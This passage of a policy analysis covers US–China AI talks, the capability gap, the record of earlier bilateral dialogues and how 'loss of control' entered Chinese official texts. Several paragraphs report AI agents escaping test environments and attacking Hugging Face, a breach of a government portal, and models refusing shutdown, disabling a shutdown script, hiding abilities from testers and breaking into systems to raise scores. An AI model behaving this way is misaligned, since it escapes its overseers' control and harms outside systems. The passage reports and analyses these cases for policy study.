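By other measures, the gap looks almost closed. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports Stanford University's finding that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7 per cent apart, with 50 leading models from the United States and 30 from China. A small difference in scores can still mean a lag of several months, and estimates of the lag depend heavily on who picks the tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model about two months behind the American leaders in April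 2026, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put it about eight months behind. CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, but it chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that are not public.

CAISI's method also helps show what eight months means in practice. Its analysts treat models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

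P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

Every extra 200 points on the reported ability scale triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time, which is a larger difference than "eight months" suggests.

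In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a shorter lag, but it tested only cyber skills. The Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

These lags are surprisingly short given the difference in compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the world's AI compute has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, sevenfold growth takes about 20 months, so a country with a seventh of America's compute has roughly what America had 20 months ago. Chinese developers are much less than 20 months behind. They can build on published research, train on the outputs of American models and rent chips abroad, although the November restrictions limit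 such rentals.

Compute still matters in ways that test scores don't measure. It limits how many copies of a model a country can run and how many experiments its labs can try. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee that Chinese labs, especially start-ups, are short of both compute and capital. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

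### What a lead does to the willingness to talk

Fear of China affects American policy. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, writing for interest.co.nz, calls it US technology companies' main argument against regulation. The Economist reported that Bessent told the Wall Street Journal in April, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* goes further, arguing that states will keep racing even when catastrophe is likely, because they think defeat would be worse.

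But the premise that neither country will restrain itself is too strong. Washington has already delayed American models for its own reasons. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could threaten the country's political security and critical infrastructure, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). A government with those worries has reason to control its own developers whatever the Americans do. The Carnegie Endowment proposal for "AI safety in parallel" relies on motives like these. Fear of a rival probably limits how much restraint a government will accept, especially for steps that slow its laboratories rather than make them test more carefully.

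The American lead makes binding limits especially hard to negotiate. Suppose the two governments wanted to limit compute, with the United States starting at 72 units and China at 10.

- A freeze at current levels would lock in a sevenfold American advantage.
- An equal ceiling of 50 units would force the United States to cut its compute by almost a third while China could increase its own fivefold.
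- Equal growth of 20 per cent a year would widen the gap from 62 units to more than 74 in the first year.

American negotiators would reject the equal ceiling, and Chinese negotiators would reject the other two. Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century have left officials wary of deals that might slow the country down or keep it in the second tier. The short American lead also makes agreement harder. McGuire has argued that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and a government that expects to catch up has reason to put off any limit until then.

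A lead is less of an obstacle to talks about methods and incidents, because these don't require rules on what each country may have. The leader usually encounters a new danger first. With a lag of seven months, Chinese developers can expect to face around August a failure that American developers observe in January, so they have good reason to want to hear about it. The American side has less to learn about the frontier in return, and officials in Washington may ask why they should give the warning. One reason is that Chinese models are also used outside China.

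### Dangers behind the frontier

Some of the most serious risks appear at the frontier first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reported. Loss of control will probably remain mostly a frontier problem, because more capable systems are better at getting around their operators' restrictions.

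Misuse is different, because a criminal only needs a model that is good enough. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, it never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models did so on about 20.

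Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. In earlier tests, only four publicly released closed models had finished the attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run company. But when the institutes published their assessment, Moonshot was due to release the model's weights within four days.

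An agreement that covered only the most capable models would not address this kind of danger. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026.

This weakens the case that two governments are enough, since developers in other countries can publish such models too. But it strengthens the case that China is necessary, because Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models. Decisions made in China therefore affect what criminals elsewhere can obtain far more than its tenth of the world's compute would suggest. Beijing would have to use that influence before a model is released, while its officials and the developer can still decide whether to release it.

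### Who else has to take part

AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* offers a Cold War precedent for bringing in other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements with each other and also supported an international regime against the spread of nuclear weapons. The precedent is less encouraging than it sounds, because France and China refused to sign the 1963 test ban and kept testing.

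Some countries also have leverage over AI that few had over nuclear weapons. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and Japanese companies supply essential materials and equipment. If the United States and China wanted to limit compute, they would need these suppliers to report where the chips went. Washington already works with Japan and others on AI supply chains through an initiative called Pax Silica. But though a supplier can refuse to sell to a laboratory, it can't control how the laboratory tests its models. The two governments can therefore exchange testing methods without the suppliers, even though the suppliers could block a deal on compute.

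Capable laboratories in other countries are a weaker objection for now. Their number depends on the threshold for counting them. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses 10²³ operations of training compute, which can cost as little as a few hundred thousand dollars, an amount companies and universities in many countries could afford. Far fewer laboratories work at the frontier. In a chart that Dror Poleg drew from Epoch's data in August 2026, the United States and China have nearly all of the estimated training compute. Some of the American share depends on people elsewhere, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. New data centres in the Gulf, Europe and Asia could also change the distribution within a few years, so a two-country arrangement would need a way to admit other countries.

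A more immediate problem is that officials can't warn each other about incidents that companies haven't reported to them. Five American companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, and most of the people who know how the models fail work for companies. Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Adding more countries to the talks would not fix this, because each government has to make its own reporting rules, and both have the power to do so.

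Whether two countries are enough therefore depends on what they are trying to do. They can set up a channel on their own to prevent misunderstandings between themselves, although the victim may be a third country, as in the Australian breach. To limit compute, they would need the cooperation of the chip suppliers. To keep dangerous models away from criminals, they would need the cooperation of every country whose developers might publish one.

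Chinese experts who favour the dialogue mostly recognise that two countries are not enough. The researchers who said that only China and the United States could lead were describing how to move other countries towards a framework, so they assumed that the others must eventually join it. According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned in May that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to extend the US–China consensus on human control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia.

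## Estimating the odds from earlier US–China dialogues

Even the jobs that two governments can do alone require them to keep meeting and answering each other's messages. The AI dialogue is too new to have much of a record on either count, so the best guide is what happened to earlier US–China dialogues on other subjects. Six of these can supply a rough base rate, which is the share of past cases that turned out a certain way. They covered economic and strategic affairs, safety at sea, calls between defence leaders, illegal drugs, climate change and nuclear weapons. For each, it helps to know whether it changed what either government did and whether it kept working during a crisis.

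### What became of six dialogues

The Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED) was the biggest of the earlier dialogues. President Barack Obama and President Hu Jintao set it up in 2009 to address long-term economic and strategic issues, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED)* (2015). Cabinet members from both countries met every year until 2016. Susan Thornton, an American diplomat who worked on it, says in The China Project's podcast transcript *What the U.S. got out of China engagement through the S&ED* (2021) that more than a hundred Chinese officials would fly to Washington for a round, and that her colleagues once curtained off parts of an atrium to make enough meeting rooms.

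*Engagement Revisited* (2021), an audit by the National Committee on American Foreign Policy and a Quaker organisation, examined nearly 1,000 commitments made at the dialogues between 2010 and 2016 and concluded that China had kept the vast majority. Six researchers each took about 150 published outcomes, decided whether each outcome contained a measurable commitment, and looked for public evidence such as a new regulation. They also interviewed officials from several US departments. They found no data for many outcomes, and Thornton, who oversaw the audit, had helped to run the dialogues.

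In *U.S.-China Trade* (2014), Congress's auditors at the GAO counted 114 Chinese trade and investment commitments from the Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED) and its predecessor. They also checked US government reports to see whether China had carried out a sample of ten commitments on software, but they could not tell for most of them.

A kept promise doesn't prove the dialogue changed anything, since China may already have planned the step. Daniel Jasper, who co-led the NCAFP audit, concedes that the audit could not establish causation. For instance, China promised to raise domestic consumption, which rose by about six percentage points, but Chinese planners had their own reasons to want that. A smaller case is more persuasive. American officials wanted a conservation area in Antarctic waters but could not get anyone in China to discuss it. Through the S&ED they reached a coast guard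 official with authority over the decision, and Thornton says progress followed.

The S&ED also withstood a dispute that stopped other talks. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan, 2014), a history written for Congress, recounts that China's military suspended exchanges with the Pentagon after Obama notified Congress of arms sales to Taiwan in January 2010. The S&ED still met in Beijing that May. In 2017, Trump and Xi replaced it with a new economic dialogue. The Cipher Brief later quoted a commission's finding that the new dialogue had concluded without concrete agreements or a future agenda.

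The military dialogues have a worse record. In January 1998 the two defence ministries signed the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, usually called the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). They wanted a common understanding of what their ships and aircraft were doing near each other. But as Kan points out, the agreement only arranged meetings, with no rules for encounters and no plan for communicating in a crisis.

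In July 2000 Randy Schriver, formerly the Pentagon's country director for China, called the MMCA a successful confidence-building measure. The following April a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea, and the Chinese pilot died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the authorities held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific. He had once told a Chinese naval officer that he wished he'd had the officer's telephone number during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. After the collision he had numbers for the foreign ministry and the military, but neither answered or returned his calls.

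Washington then formally proposed a hotline between the two countries' defence leaderships in February 2004, and the two sides signed an agreement on the Defense Telephone Link four years later. An American admiral first used it in May 2008, to discuss relief flights after the Sichuan earthquake. When Chinese vessels harassed US surveillance ships in March 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates did not use it. By 2013 the Obama administration was using the line for routine conversations as well as emergencies.

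Its best-known test came on 4 February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing declined, according to the AFP report *China refused call with Pentagon chief on day of balloon downing* (2023). New Hampshire Public Radio's *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call* (2023) reports that China maintained the balloon was a civilian airship that had drifted off course.

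Counternarcotics talks produced the clearest change in conduct. In December 2018 Xi promised Trump that China would control fentanyl-type drugs as a single class. Chemists had been able to alter the molecule slightly and sell a version that Chinese law did not cover. These synthetic opioids were causing a growing share of American overdose deaths. The new controls took effect in May 2019, and direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States fell sharply. But Chinese suppliers began selling precursors, the chemicals used to make fentanyl, to criminal groups in Mexico. American deaths from synthetic opioids roughly doubled between 2019 and 2021.

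China suspended counternarcotics cooperation with the United States in August 2022. In November 2023, China agreed to resume cooperation and the United States lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police forensic institute. In 2024, China imposed controls on three more fentanyl precursors.

The two governments announced a climate working group in their Glasgow declaration of November 2021, but it had barely begun when China broke off climate talks the following August. Officials revived it in November 2023. That month China published the methane control plan it had promised in the declaration, but the plan set no target for total methane emissions. The group's work ended after Trump returned to office in January 2025.

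Talks on nuclear arms control were the shortest-lived. Officials met in Washington in November 2023, for the first time in almost five years, and announced no agreement. In July 2024 China suspended the talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later Biden and Xi issued their statement on human control of nuclear weapons, so suspending the formal talks did not prevent agreement elsewhere.

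| Dialogue | Interruption or end | Changed conduct? | Kept working in a crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic and Economic Dialogue (2009) | Replaced in 2017 | Yes, on some issues | Yes |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (1998) | Meetings cancelled in August 2022, resumed in April 2024 | Not clearly | No |
| Defense Telephone Link (2008) | Call refused in February 2023 | Not clearly | No |
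| Counternarcotics work (expanded from 2018) | Suspended in August 2022, resumption agreed in November 2023 | Yes, China's 2019 fentanyl controls | No |
| Climate working group (2021) | Talks suspended in August 2022, ended in 2025 | Not clearly | No |
| Nuclear arms control talks (2023) | Suspended in July 2024 | No | No |

Two of the six dialogues changed conduct, and one kept working in a crisis. The number that changed conduct rises to three if we credit the climate group with the methane plan, and falls to one if we leave out the S&ED because nobody can show that it caused the changes.

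### Why the talks stopped or achieved little

China has repeatedly broken off talks to punish the United States over something else. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks, including the MMCA meetings (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). The eight measures it announced also included suspending cooperation on drugs and climate (Newsquawk, *Chinese Foreign Ministry says it will take more counter-measures*). The announcement stopped three of the six dialogues.

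Washington has interrupted contacts too. It suspended military contacts after the Tiananmen killings in 1989, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld restricted them again after the EP-3 collision. In 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing over the balloon the day before an American fighter shot it down. In the six cases here, however, China caused every interruption, while changes of government in the United States ended two dialogues. The AI dialogue faces both risks, since a new arms sale to Taiwan could come at any time and a new American president will take office in January 2029.

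Suspending talks is a convenient way to punish the other side when it wants them more. Kan describes a long argument in Washington over whether officials give China's military leverage by prizing military contacts. Beijing may be less tempted to cut an AI incident channel, because it would lose early warnings from the country that is ahead in AI. A written agreement not to suspend the channel over unrelated disputes would still be sensible, though a government angry enough could ignore it.

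Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, treats the 2023 balloon episode as a warning that officials may not use an AI hotline when they need it. He writes that the Chinese military did not connect the call. The public statements describe this as a refusal. China's defence ministry said, in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2023), that the American action had "failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue". Better equipment or a round-the-clock duty officer would therefore not have helped.

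Such decisions have causes beyond the balloon incident. American officers generally want rules that let ships and aircraft operate near each other safely. China's military wants American reconnaissance off its coast to stop, and a good safety system would make that reconnaissance less risky for the United States. At an MMCA meeting in 2010, the Chinese side blamed any danger entirely on American operations, which implied that another collision would be the Americans' fault. Kurt Campbell, a senior US diplomat under Obama and Biden, has argued that Chinese strategists also see uncertainty as a deterrent, which gives them a reason to avoid being too predictable.

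Some of this would carry over to AI. If a Chinese model helped criminals attack an American hospital, officials in Beijing might see an early phone call as an admission of fault. But unlike the balloon call, which came from the side that had just used force, an AI warning would often come from the side whose system had gone wrong, and the country under attack would have an obvious interest in answering.

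Mismatched delegations cause less dramatic failures. The United States sent representatives of several services to MMCA meetings, while China mostly sent naval officers, although its air force and maritime law enforcement ships were also involved in dangerous encounters. The delegations to the Geneva AI talks in 2024 had a similar problem. The mismatch often reflects a disagreement about how talks should work. A 1999 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, which Kan summarises, found that the Americans wanted to begin with practical contacts and build up to strategic agreement, while the Chinese wanted strategic agreement first. In 2011 Chen Zhou, a Chinese military researcher, said that Western militaries want transparency so that they can trust each other, while China's military wants trust before it offers transparency.

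If a proposal starts the AI dialogue with a technical exchange and leaves politics for later, Chinese officials may see that order as an American preference rather than a neutral one. Beijing reportedly asked for technical engagement during preparations in July 2026, which suggests that AI might be an exception.

Dialogues can also produce little besides meetings. Talks under the MMCA went on for eight years before the first joint search-and-rescue exercise in 2006. The S&ED had the opposite problem of too many announcements. Hinck (2017) studied more than 160 documents from its eight rounds and found that both tracks focused on producing ever more tangible outcomes. After the 2010 round, Project 2049 Institute's *The Not-so Strategic Dialogue* (2010) dismissed the list of 26 outcomes and suggested a diplomatic maxim, "the bigger the delegation, the smaller the results". By 2016 analysts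 in both countries were complaining of too many officials with too little power, according to South China Morning Post's *Building a better table*.

Vague outcomes can still be useful. Jasper argues that a broad statement from a Chinese leader could serve as an instruction to the bureaucracy, giving working-level officials more room in the next round. If he is right, a phrase about keeping AI under human control could matter later even though it commits nobody to anything now. One sign of this would be a Chinese ministry or agency citing the phrase when it issues a new rule.

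### What the productive dialogues shared

The fentanyl controls and the better S&ED results both involved steps that China could take itself, through a regulation or a decision by an identifiable agency, and that outsiders could check afterwards. Leaders had also publicly endorsed the work. Thornton says this made meetings easier to get, because Chinese officials who would otherwise have avoided meeting Americans could see that it was safe to attend.

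China also had something to gain. Xi promised the fentanyl controls as he and Trump agreed a truce in their trade war. After the 2008 financial crisis, both governments feared another collapse, and their specific S&ED commitments on financial derivatives addressed one of the causes of that crisis. Neither case required Beijing to accept a weaker military position, which it believed the Americans wanted from the MMCA.

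Working relationships from the S&ED also helped. Rorry Daniels, one of the NCAFP auditors, reports that US officials used them when unexpected problems came up, because they knew whom to call and what that person cared about. In 2014 the two countries worked together against Ebola in West Africa, with the US contributing technical expertise and China contributing resources for containment centres. That cooperation also drew on earlier joint work on infectious disease, so the S&ED deserves only part of the credit. Personal contacts are also of little use when the person at the other end has orders not to answer, as Prueher found in 2001.

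China did what it had promised on fentanyl, but the American death toll still rose because suppliers changed what they sold. A future AI agreement could fail in the same way if it restricted one kind of dangerous release and developers published the same capability in another form. Negotiators should expect such substitution and ask early what the substitute is likely to be.

### How much six cases can tell us

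If the six dialogues were a random sample, two successes would suggest a one-in-three chance that a new dialogue changes conduct, with a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 78 per cent. The real uncertainty is even greater, because the calculation assumes that the cases are independent, and Pelosi's visit interrupted three of them at once.

The record of earlier dialogues is also not a random sample. People remember dialogues that collapsed in public, but they may never hear of a crisis that a phone call prevented. Suppose officials use a channel in ten incidents and settle eight of them. If the press hears about both failures but only two of the successes, the channel will appear to fail half the time, when it really fails one time in five. Some American observers wanted the Pentagon to prepare transcripts of every call on the Defense Telephone Link. Even confidential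 transcripts would let later officials judge the link on more than its famous failures.

The record is biased the opposite way on results, because governments advertise what their talks have achieved. Some interviewees in the NCAFP audit said that the State and Treasury departments took credit for things that did not depend on the S&ED. The record therefore probably understates how often channels work in a crisis and overstates how much they change conduct.

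Uneventful dialogues are easy to leave out of the count. The US–China Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade dates back to 1983, according to Jasper, and was still operating when the S&ED began. GAO attributed 184 Chinese commitments since 2004 to it. The commission rarely appears in arguments about whether dialogue with China works, perhaps because it never failed dramatically. Adding it to the table would raise the share of dialogues that lasted. It is relevant to the AI dialogue because the two governments now run that dialogue through their trade teams. Agreements such as the 2015 cyber accord and the 2020 trade deal are a separate matter, because they are evidence of whether governments keep a particular promise rather than whether a standing dialogue survives.

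Four of the five dialogues that China interrupted resumed within two years. Climate talks resumed after about three months, and the two defence chiefs spoke again in April 2024. But a channel for handling incidents has to work on the day of the incident. The Watch, a magazine published by the US Northern Command, notes that military talks in 2024 and 2025 still did not provide a reliable crisis link.

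A reasonable starting estimate is therefore that the AI dialogue has about a one in three chance of identifiably changing what either government does, and a better than even chance that one side interrupts it at some point. The talks are part of the trade consultations, which is a reason to expect them to last somewhat longer than the military dialogues did. The estimate for changed conduct should rise if the two governments name a specific step that an agency can carry out, such as a rule on which incidents to report, and fall below a third if they keep announcing only general aims.

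### What former negotiators expect

Before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel polled seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track II work on AI safety. Each rated twelve possible topics for the AI dialogue from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that government talks would lead to meaningful progress, and on value, meaning the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

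Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation on the topics was valuable. They disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials gave only two topics a better than 50 per cent chance of a productive dialogue:

- nuclear risk;
- using new AI models to find and close security holes in open source software.

The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the top four topics were AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and renewed discussion of nuclear risk. He suggests starting with the first three, because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests mostly align.

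The groups are too small to support fine distinctions. If one of the seven officials changed a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average would rise by almost 0.3. That could move a topic from just below the middle of the scale to just above it, so exactly which topics are on the list of two means little. The Track II group's optimism across many topics is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same six people rated all of them and one optimistic respondent can raise every average.

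How Kimmel found his respondents matters as much as their number. He recruited the officials from his own professional contacts and the Track II participants through contacts and referrals. People who know one another may have learned the same lessons from the same failed meetings. He also took some of the topics from an existing paper on promising subjects for US–China dialogue, so it is unsurprising that both groups found them valuable.

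The poll can still show that a group of experienced negotiators sees feasibility, rather than importance, as the main obstacle, though not how common that view is among former officials or whether it is right. The former officials polled may be too pessimistic because they remember the talks that collapsed, and the Track II participants may be too optimistic because no one at their meetings has to commit a government. The officials' confidence about nuclear risk is surprising, since the arms control talks were the least productive of the six dialogues, but they may have been thinking of the 2024 Biden–Xi statement.

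The seven former officials all served the United States, so their feasibility ratings are partly guesses about what Beijing would accept. Asking retired Chinese negotiators to rate the same twelve topics would require few resources and would show where the two sides' expectations overlap.

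## Testing whether dialogue changes what officials believe about AI risk

The former officials in Kimmel's poll were judging what Beijing would accept now. Many supporters of dialogue hope that repeated contact will gradually change what each government wants, by teaching officials what the other side fears and spreading technical ideas about risk. If that happens, several years of meetings could be worthwhile even without an agreement.

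The claim covers three effects that outsiders can easily confuse:

- An official may learn a fact, for example that a model under test disabled its own shutdown script.
- An official may adopt a new view of the national interest, and decide that such a model endangers China even if a Chinese company built it.
- An official may learn only the right words, and repeat them abroad while deciding everything as before.

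All three can lead an official to say the same thing in a speech. A new view of the national interest should also lead to decisions that involve some sacrifice, such as a rule that delays a domestic company's release. Even such a decision doesn't show that the talks changed the official's mind, because the official may have learned from an accident or from scientists at home.

### What studies of security talks found

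In a 1992 article, the political scientist Emanuel Adler traced the idea of nuclear arms control from the American strategists and scientists who developed it around 1960 to the Kennedy administration, which took it up, and then to Soviet experts and officials. The strategists and scientists had argued, among other things, that missile defences would only make the other side build more missiles. When US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin rejected it angrily, but five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences.

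Cost is the obvious alternative explanation for why the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty. Its defences around Moscow were expensive and could not have stopped a large attack, and the United States had begun to build a system of its own. A government that had learned nothing from American theorists might still have signed to avoid a contest it expected to lose. Adler's history is good evidence that the theorists' idea reached Moscow, but weaker evidence that the Soviet government would not have signed without it.

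Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) uses Soviet archives, memoirs and interviews to trace Soviet policy on nuclear tests, missile defence and conventional forces from the 1950s to the end of the Cold War. Soviet scientists who met Western colleagues at private conferences brought proposals home and urged their leaders to adopt them. In 1986, under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site to show that outsiders could monitor a test ban.

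But Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power the year before, with a weak economy and good reasons to cut military spending. Evangelista compared several leaders and found that similar advice fared very differently depending on who was in charge. He concluded that it is hard for outside ideas to enter a centralised state, but that such a state can act on them quickly once its leader agrees. If China works the same way, expert contacts could seem useless for years before having a large effect.

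The closest precedent is Alastair Iain Johnston's *Social States* (2008), which examines Chinese officials in international security institutions between 1980 and 2000. Johnston used documents and interviews to look for cooperation that material rewards and threats could not easily explain. Chinese diplomats were suspicious of the ASEAN Regional Forum, an Asia-Pacific security discussion group, when they joined it in 1994. Some of those who worked on it later argued within their own government for multilateral security talks. Johnston called this persuasion and distinguished it from mimicry, in which newcomers copy the local vocabulary and habits, and from social influence, in which a state goes along to win praise or avoid shame.

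He used social influence to explain why China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, when it had conducted 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000. Sceptics can answer that China had just finished its last series of tests and was under pressure to sign. They can also argue that Chinese diplomats liked the regional forum because it might weaken American alliances. The persuasion finding is harder to dismiss, because the change was clearest among the people most exposed to the forum, but those people did not set China's security policy.

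### How "loss of control" entered Chinese texts

President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that he said there that AI should "always remain under human control". A Chinese government expert committee had put the same phrase into a set of ethical norms for AI in September 2021, before Beijing and Washington had held any talks on the subject. Xi's use of the phrase therefore need not reflect those talks, although it was new in 2026 for someone of his rank to say it.

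Officials later described a more specific danger. In September 2024, under the guidance of China's cyberspace regulator, the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) published its first AI safety framework. The framework said nobody could rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power. A second edition expanded the scenario in 2025. A third appeared on 14 September 2026, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

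| Chinese text or speech | What it added | Time since the last official AI round with the US | What else had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | AI that copies itself and seeks power | 4 months | Scientists' meeting in Beijing in March; Chinese papers on power-seeking |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence; a principle of preventing loss of control | 16 months | Scientists' meeting in Shanghai in July |
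| Rules for AI agents, May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" as a named risk | 24 months | Chinese warnings about the OpenClaw agent in March; Mythos in April |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Endorsement by the top leader | 26 months | Agreement between the presidents in May to start a dialogue |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | AI that improves itself; agents that break out of tests | 28 months | Attack on Hugging Face in July |

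Official talks can explain very little of this. Only the first framework came out reasonably soon after a round of talks, and technical experts wrote it, not the foreign-policy specialists who had gone to Geneva. The third edition came out five days before the September 2026 round began.

Track II has a better claim to have changed officials' beliefs, but the drafters of the first framework could have drawn entirely on Chinese research. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and proposed red lines that included AI copying itself without human approval and seeking power. Both ideas appeared in the framework six months later, but Chinese researchers were already working on them. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in the half-year before May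 2024. Some tested models for power-seeking and "self-awareness", a term that appears in the framework but not in the scientists' red lines.

Dates alone cannot show whether dialogue changed what officials believe, because the meetings are too frequent. Chinese and Western groups have held a dozen Track II or similar discussions since 2023, according to The Korea Times. If those twelve had fallen at random over three years, the chance that at least one took place in the three months before any given document would be 1 − (11/12)^12, or about 65 per cent. For six months, it would be 89 per cent. Almost any Chinese text on AI will therefore follow a Track II meeting, whether or not the meeting influenced it.

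Concordia AI's later figures also suggest that official talks don't explain China's growing attention to AI risk. Monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, when the two governments held no official talks on AI. The growth may partly reflect the general boom in AI research. Measuring these papers as a share of all AI papers would correct for that. The figures also measure what researchers study rather than what officials believe. Concordia AI is itself involved in unofficial dialogue, since it hosts forums where foreign and Chinese experts meet.

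Officials' responses to incidents are easier to trace than their responses to dialogue. AI Safety in China reported that in March 2026 China's cybersecurity emergency team and its state security ministry both warned the public about OpenClaw, an AI agent that had suddenly become popular. Two months later, Chinese regulators issued their rules for agents. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reported that on 1 September Wang Lihong, an official at the cyberspace regulator, urged vigilance about models that escape test environments and attack real systems. That description matches what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face.

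A boxed passage in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers and broke into outside systems to improve their scores. It does not credit any dialogue. Dialogue may still have contributed, since a standards committee would be unlikely to cite a private conversation, but published reports were enough to supply the facts.

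Xi's speech is an exception. He gave it three days before OpenAI, according to its incident report, found that its agents had probably carried out the attack. His speechwriters therefore were not persuaded by the most famous case of AI escaping control.

Two people who followed the Chinese debate closely give technology more credit than diplomacy for changing Chinese thinking, though not all the credit. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan says that thinking evolved largely in response to the technology, helped by domestic groups that brought the issue to the leadership. His account fits the second framework, which also gave much more attention to jobs. Its drafters were taking a broader view of AI, and American negotiators had not been pressing them about unemployment.

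Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China in Biden's National Security Council, recalls that Beijing first gave the Americans "a cold shoulder" when they proposed AI safety talks. It agreed, he says, when it saw that the world expected leadership from the two powers and that talking had little downside. He isn't sure whether the Americans "wore them down or won them over". His account is evidence that contact changed China's position, but only on whether to hold talks. The motives he describes are also closer to what Johnston calls social influence than to persuasion.

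Ideas can also spread without officials from the two countries negotiating or meeting. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international bodies compiled the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), including Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. Researchers at Fudan University summarized it the month it came out in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026). By May, according to AI Safety in China, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential Chinese think tank, had cited the report in an essay warning about loss of control.

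### New words and old priorities

Chinese officials now talk about losing control of AI. It is less clear whether they see preventing this as a new interest, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may want to keep a model from escaping, or to keep rumours about the Party off the internet. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but warns that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies.

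The state security minister, Chen Yixin, gave the most detailed official account of China's fears in an article published on 13 September 2026, a day before the third framework. Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, translates the opening, in which Chen calls AI a new arena for rivalry among major powers. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he went on to warn of hostile propaganda, cyberattacks, foreign spying, data leaks and changes in warfare. All of these examples involve people misusing AI rather than a system acting against its operators.

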